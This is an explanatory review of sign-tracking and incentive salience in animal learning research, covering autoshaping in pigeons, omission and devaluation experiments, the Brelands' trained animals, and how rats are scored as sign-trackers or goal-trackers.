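# Sign-tracking and incentive salience: how reward cues come to be wanted in themselves

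## Cues, rewards and the kinds of learning involved

Sign-tracking is a learned behaviour in which an animal approaches and handles a signal for a reward, although nothing it does to the signal brings the reward. In the usual demonstration, a retractable lever slides out of the wall of a rat's small chamber and a light behind it comes on. Eight seconds later the lever slides back, and a banana-flavoured pellet drops into a food cup next to it. The pellet comes whether or not the rat touches the lever. Yet after a few days, some rats head for the lever as soon as it appears and gnaw it until it withdraws. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) lists pressing, sniffing, nibbling and biting among the things these animals do to the lever.

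The procedure has changed little. Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, pooled six years of such experiments on 1,878 rats. Each rat had five daily sessions of 25 trials, with 30 to 150 seconds between trials. Ramos, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a neurochemical signature of the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus*, used the same eight-second lever presentation and the same 25 trials.

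Sign-tracking rats spend effort on the lever even though they know where and when the food arrives. Extreme hunger does not explain this, because the rats in the pooled experiments could eat as much as they liked outside the chamber. They had also learned where to find the food, having spent one or two sessions collecting pellets from the cup before the lever was introduced. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, ran a version with drops of sugar water and timed how quickly the rats reached the sugar once the lever had gone. The rats got there within ten seconds on 97% of trials, and took about 0.6 seconds on average. Those that engaged most with the lever were as quick as the rest.

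Evolution may be part of the answer. Outside the laboratory, the sign of food and the food are usually in the same place. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a hungry bird that pecks at a worm-hole before any worm is visible. Going to the sign would serve such a bird well, and it seems counterproductive only when an experimenter separates the sign from the food. Evolution may explain why the tendency exists, but we have to look at what a rat learns to explain how a particular piece of metal comes to attract it within five days.

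### Two kinds of learning

A *reward*, in this field, is an outcome that an animal will approach or work for, such as food, water or a mate. A reward's value can change, and animals partly have to learn it from experience. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment by the psychologist Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let some of them eat their fill and gave all of them the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones, because they had only encountered this food while hungry and had not learned that it was worth less to them when full. When pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials.

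A *conditioned stimulus*, or cue, is an event that was at first neutral for the animal but has since come regularly before a reward. In the opening example, the cue is the lever. This regular order is essential. Meyer and colleagues report that 51 rats that received levers and pellets at unrelated times did not learn to go to either the lever or the cup when the lever appeared.

*Pavlovian learning* is learning that one event predicts another, whatever the animal does. It is named after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at a signal for food. *Instrumental learning*, also known as operant learning, is learning that an action brings an outcome. In an early example, Edward Thorndike put cats in a puzzle box, from which they could escape to a piece of food by working the latch. Over repeated trials, the cats became more likely to work the latch.

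Instrumental and Pavlovian procedures differ only in whether the animal must act to get the food, but this difference is hard to see in the animal's behaviour. The psychologist B. F. Skinner treated the rat's lever press and the pigeon's peck at a lit disc as model cases of instrumental behaviour, and thought Pavlovian learning mainly involved glands and smooth muscle. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, call this view outdated, because both responses also appear under purely Pavlovian procedures. A rat pressing a lever may be working for food or reacting to an object that predicts food, and the press looks much the same in either case.

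They also point out that an experimenter can remove the instrumental part of a Pavlovian procedure by cancelling the food whenever the animal touches the cue, but nobody has a way to remove the Pavlovian part of an instrumental task. An animal that presses a lever for food also sees the lever before the food arrives, so any instrumental task gives it a chance to learn the Pavlovian relation as well. Most reward-seeking outside the laboratory presumably involves both kinds of learning.

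Both kinds of learning have been described in terms of surprise. The quantity that matters is the *reward prediction error*:

error = reward received − reward expected

The first pellet to follow the lever is unexpected, so the error is large and the rat learns a good deal. By the hundredth pellet the error is close to zero and there is little left to learn. Merely putting a cue and a reward close together in time is therefore not enough, as the review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (2017) explains: the reward has to be unexpected. (Whether the brain chemical dopamine carries this error signal or something closer to desire is a long-running dispute.)

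The animal can store what it learns in two forms. *Model-free learning* keeps a running estimate of how good something has been, without representing which outcome follows it. Rigoli calls this estimate a *cached value*. *Model-based learning* works out the value when the animal needs it, from a representation of what leads to what and how much each outcome is currently worth. For a rat in front of the lever, the model-free version is roughly "the lever is good", and the model-based version is roughly "the lever leads to a pellet, and pellets are good today". Both versions favour the lever while the pellets stay good, so an observer would struggle to tell them apart until the pellets go bad.

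### When a cue is also an incentive

A cue can predict a reward well without being attractive, in the way that a timetable predicts a bus. Meyer and colleagues distinguish a "cold" stimulus, which informs, from a "hot" one, which can also move the animal to act. They call the hot kind an *incentive stimulus*. Its motivational pull is its *incentive salience*, or "wanting". Researchers put "wanting" in quotation marks because it does not imply a conscious wish, and because they separate it from "liking", the pleasure that a reward gives.

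Researchers call a cue an incentive stimulus if it has three properties, and there is a standard test for each.

An animal attends to an incentive stimulus and approaches it. The test for this is *conditioned approach*, the procedure described at the start of this section. The equipment counts how often the rat deflects the lever during the eight seconds and how often it puts its head into the food cup. Going to the cup during those seconds, known as *goal-tracking*, is just as much a learned response as going to the lever. According to Ramos and colleagues, the lever acquires predictive value for both goal-trackers and sign-trackers, but becomes desirable in its own right only for sign-trackers.

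Animals will also work to obtain an incentive stimulus. The test for this, *conditioned reinforcement*, requires the animal to learn an action it has never performed for food. In the version that Meyer and colleagues describe, the experimenters replaced the food cup with the lever on the day after training and added a small hole on either side. A nose poke into one hole brought the lever out for two to four seconds, while a poke into the other did nothing. The rats received no food during the 40-minute test. A rat that is only restless should poke into both holes about equally, so the extra pokes into the working hole measure how much the rat will do to see the lever.

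Finally, an incentive stimulus spurs the animal to seek the reward by other means. The main test of this is called *Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*. Lewon and Domjan describe an early example by the psychologist William Estes. Rats first heard a tone before food, in a chamber that had no lever. They then learned to press a lever for food, with no tone. In the last phase, pressing no longer produced anything, and Estes played the tone from time to time. The rats pressed more when the tone was on. They had never heard the tone while learning to press, so they could not simply have learned to press when they heard it.

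Transfer effects can be specific or general. In *specific* transfer, a cue for pellets increases responding for pellets in particular. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) describes the usual design, which uses two sounds, two foods and a separate lever for each food. In *general* transfer, the cue increases responding for other foods too. Only general transfer changes when a hungry animal has eaten its fill. Meyer and colleagues suggest, as an analogy that still needs testing, that sign-tracking resembles general transfer and goal-tracking resembles specific transfer.

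Another test of the same property is *reinstatement*. The experimenter trains an animal to respond for a reward, withholds the reward until the animal stops responding, and then brings back the cue to see whether responding resumes. This test is relevant to research on relapse to drug use.

The three properties tend to go together, but only loosely. In two datasets, Meyer and colleagues found correlations of 0.62 and 0.64 between how strongly a rat favoured the lever over the cup and how much it later worked to see the lever. These correlations are substantial for behavioural data, but they leave about 60% of the variation unexplained.

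*The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus* (Meyer, Cogan and Robinson, 2014) compared a lever with a tone as the signal for food. With the tone, every rat went to the food cup and none became a sign-tracker. But the tone still worked as a conditioned reinforcer, equally well in rats that would have approached a lever and in rats that would not. An animal can therefore work for a cue that it does not approach, and a rat that is indifferent to the lever may still find other cues desirable.

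Experimenters usually use sounds as cues in transfer tests, because a lever or light with a definite location can draw the animal away from the thing it is supposed to press. Much of the evidence that cues spur other actions therefore comes from tones, while much of the evidence that cues attract animals comes from levers and lights. Results from one kind of cue may not carry over to the other.

### Three meanings of "wanted in itself"

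Researchers often write that a sign-tracker wants the cue in itself. This can mean at least three things, which differ in how strong the claim is and how good the evidence for it is.

The most modest meaning of "wanted in itself" is that the animal approaches the cue even though approaching it brings no reward. The basic lever experiment doesn't settle whether this happens, because the pellet drops right after the rat has been gnawing the lever, and that coincidence might strengthen the gnawing just as a deliberate reward would. The *omission procedure* removes this problem by cancelling the food on any trial in which the animal touches the cue. In experiments that Lewon and Domjan review, pigeons and rats still come to touch it. The evidence for this first meaning is therefore strong, but an animal might still go to the lever only because of the food it stands for.

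A more demanding meaning is that the animal will work for the cue when no reward follows. The nose-poke test is evidence for this, and many laboratories have obtained the basic result. Rigoli defines an end as something the animal values as such, and a means as something it seeks only for what comes next. A rat that pokes its nose into a hole to see the lever might still be treating the lever as a means, expecting a pellet to follow as it always has. Removing the food cup makes that expectation less reasonable but does not eliminate it. Animals also gradually stop working for a cue that no longer comes with any reward, which could be because they give up on the food or because the lever loses a value of its own.

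The third and strongest meaning is that the animal still pursues the cue after the reward has lost its value. Experimenters check for this with a *devaluation test*. They first train the animal with the cue and the food. Then, with the cue absent, they make the food repellent, usually by letting the animal eat some and injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes sickness. Finally, they present the cue again without any food. An animal that wants the cue only as a route to the food should now lose interest in it, but one that has a cached value for the cue should keep pursuing it, because nothing since training has changed that value.

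Rigoli relies on an experiment of this kind by John Parkinson and colleagues. Their rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water, then learned to associate the sugar water with sickness, and afterwards still pressed a lever to produce the cue. Rigoli takes this as proof that the cue had become an end. The result shows that the rats' effort did not depend on how much they valued the sugar by then, but not that the cue's value would last indefinitely or that it came from anywhere other than the sugar. It might be fairer to describe the cue as an end for the time being.

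Parkinson's rats were working for a cue, which leaves open whether *approach* to a cue also survives devaluation. Morrison and colleagues tested this with 48 rats, half of which fell ill after drinking the sugar water in their home cages. The rats that had fallen ill went to the cup less during the next lever session, so the devaluation had evidently worked, but their attention to the lever did not drop.

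Other experiments have had different results. In *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens* (2023), experimenters paired the reward with sickness four or five times in the training chamber, and rats' lever-directed and cup-directed behaviour both fell sharply. The paper's interpretation is that sign-tracking is sensitive to devaluation, but less so than goal-tracking. A single bout of illness in the home cage can leave the lever as attractive as before, while repeated illness in the chamber where the lever appears can remove most of its attraction.

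## How pairing a signal with food makes animals approach and peck it

The lever experiments with rats grew out of an attempt to save time in training pigeons. In the 1960s, many studies of instrumental learning used hungry pigeons that pecked a *key*, a small disc on the wall that could be lit from behind. Pigeons seldom peck a key without training, so experimenters first had to *shape* the response. They watched the bird and gave it grain for facing the key, then for moving closer, and finally only for a peck. Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins tested whether a pigeon would start pecking without this training. In *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck* (1968), they reported that pairing the key with food was enough.

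Brown and Jenkins lit a key for eight seconds and then gave the pigeon grain, whatever it had been doing. Lewon and Domjan report that they tested 70 pigeons over two sessions of 80 trials, and 68 pecked the lit key at some point. Most first did so between the 20th and the 40th trial. Wasserman (1973), in *The effect of redundant contextual stimuli on autoshaping the pigeon's keypeck*, describes how the birds first became excited while the light was on, then moved towards that part of the wall, and finally pecked at the key. Brown and Jenkins coined the word *autoshaping* for this progression.

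As with the rats and their lever, the food might have strengthened the pecking because it happened to arrive just after it. In 1948 Skinner gave eight hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds regardless of their behaviour, and six of them each developed an odd routine. Skinner attributed these routines to the same kind of coincidence.

But accidental reward cannot explain a bird's first peck at the key, because the bird has made no earlier peck that food could have strengthened. Brown and Jenkins therefore measured how long each bird took to make its first peck. They compared birds that saw the light before the food with birds that saw it afterward, and with birds that received lights and food at unrelated times. Only the birds that saw the light before the food pecked reliably.

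Later pecks were harder to interpret because, in Brown and Jenkins's usual procedure, each peck turned off the light and brought the grain at once, so the bird ate slightly earlier. They also trained 12 birds whose pecks at the lit key had no effect, and Wasserman points out that seven of these pecked very little or not at all. Some started and then stopped, and one began to peck beside the key. The figure of 68 out of 70 is a count of pigeons that started pecking, and is a poor guide to how many would have continued without getting food sooner.

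### The Brelands' raccoons and pigs

Keller and Marian Breland, who were professional animal trainers, had already seen something similar. They used instrumental methods to train more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a series of failures that they could not explain with those methods.

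One raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box to get food. It quickly learned to pick up a single coin, but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it back out and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse with time, although rubbing never earned the raccoon any food, and the Brelands had to give up the exhibit.

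Their pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for one helping of food. At first a pig would do this quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months it began to drop the coin on the way, root at it with its snout, toss it in the air and root at it again. Eventually a pig could take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and did not get enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier strengthened the behaviour. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

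The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. They thought trained behaviour gradually gives way to the species' instinctive ways of getting food, such as a raccoon rubbing a crayfish to remove its shell or a pig rooting in the ground. They presented these cases as a failure of conditioning theory, because the animals were working harder than necessary and delaying their own meals.

Autoshaping helps explain these cases. The coins regularly came before food, so they were signals for food as well as tools for getting it, and the animals began to handle them like food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) lists the Brelands' animals among cases in which researchers suspect that Pavlovian and instrumental learning conflict. The pigs began well but got worse over many rewarded trips, as one would expect if the coins became attractive by being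 paired with food.

Pairing with food probably doesn't fully explain this behavior, though. In another of the Brelands' exhibits, chickens pecked plastic capsules off a slide to earn food. About 20% of the birds instead dragged capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor. They almost never did this while the capsules lay still, even though they were already earning food with them, but began when the capsules came rolling down the slide. A rolling capsule may look more like an insect to a chicken than a stationary one. The Brelands also had no comparison animals that handled the same objects without getting food, so we can't tell from their reports how much of the behavior was due to the pairing and how much to the object.

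### Evidence that the response is Pavlovian

Wasserman, Franklin and Hearst (1974) made the comparison that the Brelands lacked, using pigeons, in *Pavlovian Appetitive Contingencies and Approach Versus Withdrawal to Conditioned Stimuli in Pigeons*. They tested ten birds in a chamber with one key on the left and another on the right. On each trial, one of the keys lit up for ten seconds. The floor tilted like a seesaw, and a switch underneath recorded which side the bird was standing on. Nothing the birds did affected the light or the delivery of grain. The groups differed only in the timing of the light and the grain, and after about three weeks their results were very different.

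| Timing of light and grain | Pecking at the lit key | Share of trial time on the lit key's side |
|---|---|---|
| Grain straight after each light (3 birds) | On more than 87% of trials by the fourth session | 90–96% |
| Grain only between lights, at least 33 seconds after the last one (3 birds) | Never, in 840 trials each | 25–35% |
| Grain straight before each light (2 birds) | Never, in 800 trials each | 44–49% |
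| Lights but no grain (2 birds) | On one trial for one bird and three for the other, out of 840 each | 48–50% |

A bird that ignored the lights would spend about half its time on the lit side. The birds that saw lights without grain did this, so pigeons don't approach a key just because it is lit. When the light signaled that no grain would come for a while, the birds moved away from it. Counting pecks would not have revealed this, since neither a bird that avoids the key nor one that ignores it pecks it.

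Such early experience can have lasting effects. The three birds that had learned to avoid the light later received grain straight after it, like the first group. Two took 15 and 17 sessions to start pecking on three-quarters of the trials. After three weeks, the third was still pecking only about once a session.

Pairing a light with food is also not enough to produce pecking if food is just as likely without the light. Wessells (1974), in *An Experimental Analysis of Some Behavior-Environment Interactions in Autoshaping with Pigeons*, recounts an experiment by Elkan Gamzu and David Williams in which food had a 3% chance of arriving in every second of the session. The key lit up for at most 8.6 seconds at a time, so about one light in four came with food. The birds did not learn to peck. Gamzu and Williams then removed the food between lights. The light came with food as often as before,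 but it now signaled when food was more likely, and birds that began with this arrangement pecked at high rates.

The same experiment counts against the idea that accidental reward maintains the pecking. Some birds began with the informative light and were pecking often when Gamzu and Williams added food between light presentations. Food still followed some of these frequent pecks, so accidental reward should have kept the birds pecking. Instead, their pecking quickly fell to a low level.

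Wessells found that pigeons also prefer the more reliable of two signals. Two identical keys lit up together before food, but three out of every four times the right-hand key lit up, it did so alone and no food followed. All four birds came to peck the left-hand key when both were lit, although each key had come before food equally often.

Other experimenters tested whether a pigeon has to peck to learn. They put up a barrier that let the bird see the key light and the feeder but kept it from pecking the key. After they removed the barrier, birds that had seen the light paired with food pecked sooner than birds that had seen the two at random times, so the first group had learned about the light before they could be rewarded for pecking.

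#### Eating the light and drinking it

Jenkins and Bruce Moore found that the form of the pecks depended on the reward, whereas any sort of peck would do if food strengthened pecking by accident. According to Wessells, hungry pigeons that were given food after the light came on pecked the key briefly and forcefully, often with the beak wide open, much as they peck at grain. Thirsty pigeons that were given water pecked more slowly and gently, and made licking and swallowing movements as they did so.

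Jenkins and Moore paired one light with food and another with water in the same session, using pigeons that were both hungry and thirsty so that a difference in hunger or thirst couldn't explain a difference in pecking. Independent observers judged the pecks, and the birds tended to "eat" the food light and "drink" the water light. The difference therefore came from what each light had been paired with.

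Rats respond similarly to a lever that signals a reward. Lewon and Domjan describe the first such experiment, in which Gail Peterson and colleagues used one lever to signal a reward and another, on the opposite wall, that signalled nothing. Rats rewarded with food licked and gnawed the first lever, while those rewarded with electrical stimulation of the brain mostly sniffed and pawed it. When the reward is a sexual partner, some animals try to copulate with the signal.

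The simplest explanation is *stimulus substitution*: the animal treats the signal as if it were the reward. Brown and Jenkins had doubts about this because their pigeons became restless and explored before they began pecking the key as if it were grain. The brain-stimulation result is also hard to explain this way, because rats do not chew, lick or paw at an electric current. The reward influences how an animal responds to the signal, but the animal does not always respond to the signal as it would to the reward.

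Whether an animal pecks a signal also depends on the signal's physical nature. Wasserman trained six pigeons in a box that was dark except when the key or the feeder lit up. For a week, only one bird pecked the key, and it did so rarely. The others had still learned something. One bobbed its head in a corner, one held its head in the feeder opening, and another swayed in front of the feeder and cooed. They noticed the key light even with their backs to it because it lit up the whole box.

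Wasserman then left a lamp on throughout the session, so that only the key changed when it lit up. Within two sessions, all five of the other birds had pecked the key. A signal seems to attract pecking when it has a definite place the bird can go to. This fits the finding that when a tone precedes food, every rat goes to the food cup.

In the same experiment, four of the six birds made 50–80% of their pecks in the first two of the eight seconds that the key was lit. Neither explanation accounts well for this early burst. Accidental reward should favour pecks just before the food arrives, and Pavlovian responses also usually grow stronger as the reward approaches, so a Pavlovian explanation needs some further process to account for the timing.

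#### A light at the far end of the box

In an ordinary pigeon chamber the key is close to the feeder, so a bird that goes to the key also gets most of the way to its food. Hearst and Jenkins (1974) used a long box with the light far from the grain. The pigeons still went to the light and pecked it when it came on. They then had to walk back to the feeder, so none of these pecks came directly before eating. The grain was available only for a short time, so they missed part of their meal by making the trip.

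Lesaint and colleagues mention a harsher test by Wayne Hershberger, in which chicks could reach visible food only by running away from it. The chicks failed to learn this.

### When a peck cancels the food

A bird in the long box loses eating time, but it still gets some grain on every trial. In an omission procedure, the animal's response cancels the whole reward. Lewon and Domjan trace these procedures to Fred Sheffield, who gave dogs food after a signal unless the dog salivated during the signal. The dogs learned to salivate anyway, and one, Vicki, was still salivating after 800 trials.

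Researchers expected pigeons to have more control over pecking a key than dogs have over salivating, because pigeons peck faster, slower or not at all depending on how pecking is rewarded. David and Harriet Williams (1969) lit a key for six seconds and then gave the pigeon grain, but if the pigeon pecked the key, the light went off at once and the bird got no grain on that trial. Researchers call this schedule *negative automaintenance*.

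For ten of the pigeons, pecking the key cancelled the food from the first pairing, so they had never received food for pecking it. All ten still began to peck, and nine persisted, though some pecked much more than others. Other pigeons had previously received food for pecking. When their pecks began to cancel the food, they pecked slightly less but continued for more than 1,000 trials. According to Lesaint and colleagues, most of the Williamses' birds lost a significant amount of food because they kept pecking.

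The result extends beyond pigeons and lit keys. Lewon and Domjan report that in an experiment by Gilbert Atnip, rats learned to press an unlit lever on an omission schedule.

A bird that learns only that food follows the light, and nothing about the effect of its own pecks, should end up pecking on some trials and not on others. If it pecks on every trial, food never follows the light, so the light stops signalling food and the bird should lose interest. As it pecks less, food starts to follow the light again, and the light should regain its attraction.

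The Williamses' birds did roughly this. But we would also expect this from a bird that has partly learned that pecking prevents food, because both would peck on only some trials. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to compare pecks that prevent food with pecks that don't, while keeping the amount of food after each light the same.

### What the birds learn about the cost

Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared each pigeon's responses to a red key and a white key, shown on separate trials. A peck cancelled the food when the key was red but made no difference when it was white. They gave food after the white key about as often as the bird had received it after the red one, so that both colours would signal food equally well.

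All eight birds pecked substantially more at the white key than at the red key. When both colours lit up together on occasional test trials, the birds preferred white. When the colours swapped roles, the birds shifted their pecking. Because food followed both colours equally often, the birds must have learned something about the effect of pecking. What they learned was not enough to stop them from pecking the red key.

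The Williamses had seen a related effect in 1969. When they added a second lit key that the birds could peck without losing food, birds that could not refrain from pecking pecked that key instead. Lesaint and colleagues note that the Williamses then swapped the roles of the two keys several times. Pigeons may find it much easier to peck somewhere else than to stand in front of a food signal and do nothing.

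The pecks that persist on an omission schedule may also differ in kind from pecks made to earn food. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured how long the beak touched the key. When pecks cancelled food, almost all lasted less than 20 milliseconds. Pecks made to earn food were generally two to five times longer. When the experimenters rewarded pecks of one length and not the other, the birds changed how often they made long pecks but not how often they made short ones.

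They concluded that short pecks are part of the pigeon's ordinary feeding behaviour and that the arrival of food directly encourages them, while long pecks depend on their consequences. A bird's first pecks at the key were short on every schedule, including those where pecking earned food. Autoshaping may therefore produce the first, short pecks, and reward may then produce the long ones.

If consequences have no influence on short pecks, it is unclear why all eight birds in the experiment on red and white keys pecked less at the red one. The birds may have learned which key to approach, then pecked more or less automatically once they were in front of a lit key. That would also explain why the Williamses' birds could switch to a harmless key but could not stop pecking. Neither experiment tested this directly.

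#### Does turning off the light reward the bird?

The Williamses' procedure may have included a reward other than food. The light normally went off just as food arrived, so the bird might have learned to value the light going off. Since a peck also turned the light off, each peck could have produced a small reward even though it lost the bird its grain. In that case the persistent pecking would be instrumental.

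In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz tested whether pigeons kept pecking because each peck turned off the light. Pecks still cancelled the food, but the light now stayed on. The pigeons pecked on 50–66% of trials, and Schwartz rejected the idea that the light going off kept them pecking. However, a 1974 paper reported an experiment that supported it.

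Schwartz also asked whether pigeons peck at any signal for something important. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), one key colour came before food and another before an electric shock, and a peck prevented whichever was due. The pigeons lost food by pecking on food trials, yet held back on shock trials, when a single peck would have prevented the shock. They could obviously peck a key, so inability doesn't explain the shocks they received. The pigeons responded more to what the signal predicted than to what pecking would achieve.

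#### A failure to find persistent pecking

In *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006) put 12 pigeons on an omission schedule for 17 to 27 sessions, and pecking almost disappeared, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. They fitted a curve to the decline and estimated that the final rates would be close to *operant level*, the rate at which pigeons peck a key that has no connection with food. For more than thirty years before this study, textbooks could present the Williamses' experiment as proof that pigeons keep pecking even when pecking loses them food.

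A rate per minute is hard to compare with a percentage of trials. If the 1.3 pecks a minute was measured only while the key was lit, a six-second light would draw a peck about once every eight trials, far below the 50–66% of trials that Schwartz reported.

These birds were already in the habit of pecking before the omission schedule began. Some had been through 14 to 16 sessions in which food followed the light whether or not they pecked, and others had been through 168 to 237. A third group had learned to peck for food over 4 to 10 sessions. The omission schedule virtually eliminated pecking in all of them. This result directly contradicts the Williamses' finding that birds with a history of rewarded pecking barely slowed down.

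The drop in pecking under the omission schedule is also stronger evidence for the influence of consequences than the low rate alone would suggest. Because a peck cancels the food, a bird that pecks less gets food on more trials, and the light becomes a better signal for food. If the birds had learned only that the light predicts food, this should have brought their pecking back. They still left the key alone, even though it had become almost as reliable a signal as it was before the omission schedule began.

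The two procedures differed in a way that may matter. In the Williamses' experiment, a peck turned off the light immediately. In the 2006 experiment, according to Lesaint and colleagues, the light stayed on for a fixed time whatever the bird did, and food followed only if the bird had not pecked during that time. If the light going off had rewarded the earlier birds for pecking, one would expect the results to differ as they did. But Schwartz had also left the light on, and those pigeons pecked on at least half of the trials, so this difference cannot easily explain the whole disagreement.

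Part of the disagreement could come from what the equipment counts. A bird on an omission schedule loses its food only if its peck registers on the key. In Wasserman's experiment, where pecking had no consequences, one bird's pecks hit the plastic rim around the key and another's stopped just short of the surface, so the counter recorded neither. Wasserman and colleagues also note that birds can approach a lit key before they start pecking steadily, and sometimes approach it without steady pecking. A pigeon that still hurries to the light but pecks the wall next to it would keep its grain and appear to have learned to ignore the signal.

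Pigeons approach and peck a signal even when pecking loses them food, and they can start without ever having earned food by pecking. But losing food reduces the pecking, and under some conditions nearly abolishes it, so on balance the experiments support a weaker claim than the one usually attributed to the Williamses' work. How much pecking remains seems to vary between laboratories, for reasons nobody has identified.

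Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds may have differed, with more sign-trackers in the Williamses' sample and more goal-trackers in the later one. They reproduced both results by changing how strongly a simulated pigeon's choices depended on the Pavlovian value of the light. They chose the settings by hand to match existing data, so the simulations show that such a difference would be enough to produce both results, but not that it existed. With about a dozen pigeons in each group, a few birds with a strong preference for the key or the feeder could have strongly affected the result.

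## Sign-trackers and goal-trackers: measuring the difference

In most of the pigeon experiments, researchers counted pecks at the key, so a bird that waited at the feeder would have looked much like one that had learned nothing. Researchers who watched the whole animal saw more varied behavior. In 1937 the psychologist Karl Zener rang a bell before feeding dogs that were free to move about. Meyer and colleagues recount that some of the dogs moved slightly towards the bell and then backed up to where they could eat. Others glanced at the bell and then stared at the food pan, and others kept looking from one to the other.

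Robert Boakes described the same split among rats in 1977. When a lit lever signalled food, some of his rats went to the lever and nibbled, sniffed and bit it. Others glanced at the lever, went to the food cup, and nibbled and sniffed there before any food arrived. Meyer and colleagues note in their comparison of levers and tones that the two kinds of rat make very similar movements but aim them at different objects. Goal-trackers can be as active at the cup as sign-trackers are at the lever.

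### A score from −1 to +1

The Michigan laboratory that ran the pooled experiments on 1,878 rats at first ranked its rats by how often they touched the lever over five days, calling the top third sign-trackers and the bottom third goal-trackers. This method mislabels rats when a small batch consists entirely of keen sign-trackers, because the bottom third are still called goal-trackers. It also ignores the food cup, so a rat with 15 lever contacts and 100 cup entries ranks the same as one with 15 lever contacts and no cup entries.

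Meyer and colleagues replaced the ranking with a score that anyone using a similar procedure can calculate for a single rat. It is the average of three measures, all taken during the eight seconds when the lever is out:

response bias = (lever presses − cup entries) / (lever presses + cup entries)

probability difference = share of trials with a lever press − share of trials with a cup entry

latency score = (average delay before entering the cup − average delay before pressing the lever) / 8

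Suppose a rat presses the lever 90 times in a session and enters the cup 10 times. Its response bias is (90 − 10) / 100, or 0.8. It presses the lever on 95% of trials and enters the cup on 25%, so its probability difference is 0.7. It takes an average of 1.2 seconds to reach the lever and 6.0 seconds to reach the cup, and dividing the difference by the eight seconds gives a latency score of 0.6. The average of the three scores is 0.7. Averages range from close to −1 for a rat that only goes to the cup to close to +1 for a rat that only goes to the lever.

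By the fifth day the three measures correlate at more than 0.9, so any one of them is enough for most purposes. But they can still give different results for the same rat. If a rat runs quickly to the lever, touches it briefly and spends the rest of the eight seconds at the cup, its latency score will suggest sign-tracking while its response bias suggests goal-tracking. A drug or a brain lesion might also change one measure without affecting the others.

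A rat's final score is its average over the fourth and fifth days. Rats at +0.5 or above count as sign-trackers, rats at −0.5 or below as goal-trackers, and the rest as intermediates. To choose these limits, Meyer and colleagues examined the behaviour of 370 rats trial by trial. Rats beyond the limits visited only the lever or only the cup on more than half of their trials, while rats between the limits more often visited both within the same eight seconds. Meyer and colleagues call the cut-off "somewhat arbitrary", and they used 0.4 in later work with tones. Amissah, Tripi and colleagues (2025) still used the original formula and 0.5 cut-off to sort their rats in *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach*.

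### What the scores look like in 1,878 rats

In the pooled sample, 657 rats (35%) were sign-trackers, 650 (35%) were intermediates and 571 (30%) were goal-trackers. All were male Sprague-Dawleys, a common laboratory strain.

On the first day most scores fell on the goal-tracking side, probably because the rats had learned to eat from the cup before they saw the lever. The scores spread apart over the next few days, and by the fourth day the distribution had two humps, one towards each end. How often a rat pressed the lever was only weakly correlated with how often it entered the cup on the first day (−0.18). By the fifth day the correlation was clearly negative (−0.58), meaning that rats that did more of one tended to do less of the other.

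The two humps in the distribution of scores come partly from how the scores are calculated, so they don't by themselves show that there are two kinds of rat. A rat that never enters the cup has a response bias of exactly +1 whether it presses the lever 30 times or 300 times, so animals that differ a good deal in vigour get the same score. The probability difference has a similar ceiling. The latency score does not, which is one reason for including it. A rat also can't be at the lever and the cup at once, so a mild preference for the lever could turn into a habit of going only there.

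### Whether goal-trackers know what the lever means

Goal-trackers do not approach the lever, but the timing of their visits to the cup shows that they have learned it signals food. Over the five days, they visited the cup more and more often while the lever was out and less and less often between trials. *Cortico-striatal action control inherent of opponent cognitive-motivational styles* (2025) reports that all rats turn towards the lever when it appears, although only some go on to approach and touch it.

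Meyer and colleagues also report that the two groups learn at comparable rates, since sign-trackers get faster and more reliable at reaching the lever about as quickly as goal-trackers do at reaching the cup. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters picked each group for how strongly it showed its own response at the end of training, which partly explains the similar learning curves. The groups also do not differ systematically in how they learn other tasks for food, which gives the claim some support.

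If both groups know what the lever predicts, they might differ in how much they want the lever itself. Terry Robinson and Shelly Flagel tested this in 2009 with the nose-poke test and found that sign-trackers worked harder for the lever than goal-trackers did. The test had no food cup, so the result could not simply reflect the rats' old habit of going to one place or the other. Meyer and colleagues found that the approach score correlated with nose-poking at just over 0.6, both in Robinson and Flagel's rats and in rats from a second laboratory. For the second laboratory's rats, the old count of lever contacts gave a correlation of only 0.53.

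A much larger experiment found a much weaker relationship. In *Incentive salience attribution, “sensation-seeking” and “novelty-seeking” are independent traits*, Hughson, Horvath and colleagues (2019) put 1,598 rats of both sexes through the same two tests. The rats came from a colony descended from eight inbred strains, which makes them more genetically varied than most laboratory rats. Sign-trackers again poked more for the lever than goal-trackers did. But the approach score accounted for only 6.6% of the variation in poking (a correlation of about 0.26), compared with the roughly 40% implied by the earlier correlations. Within each sex, it accounted for even less than 6.6%.

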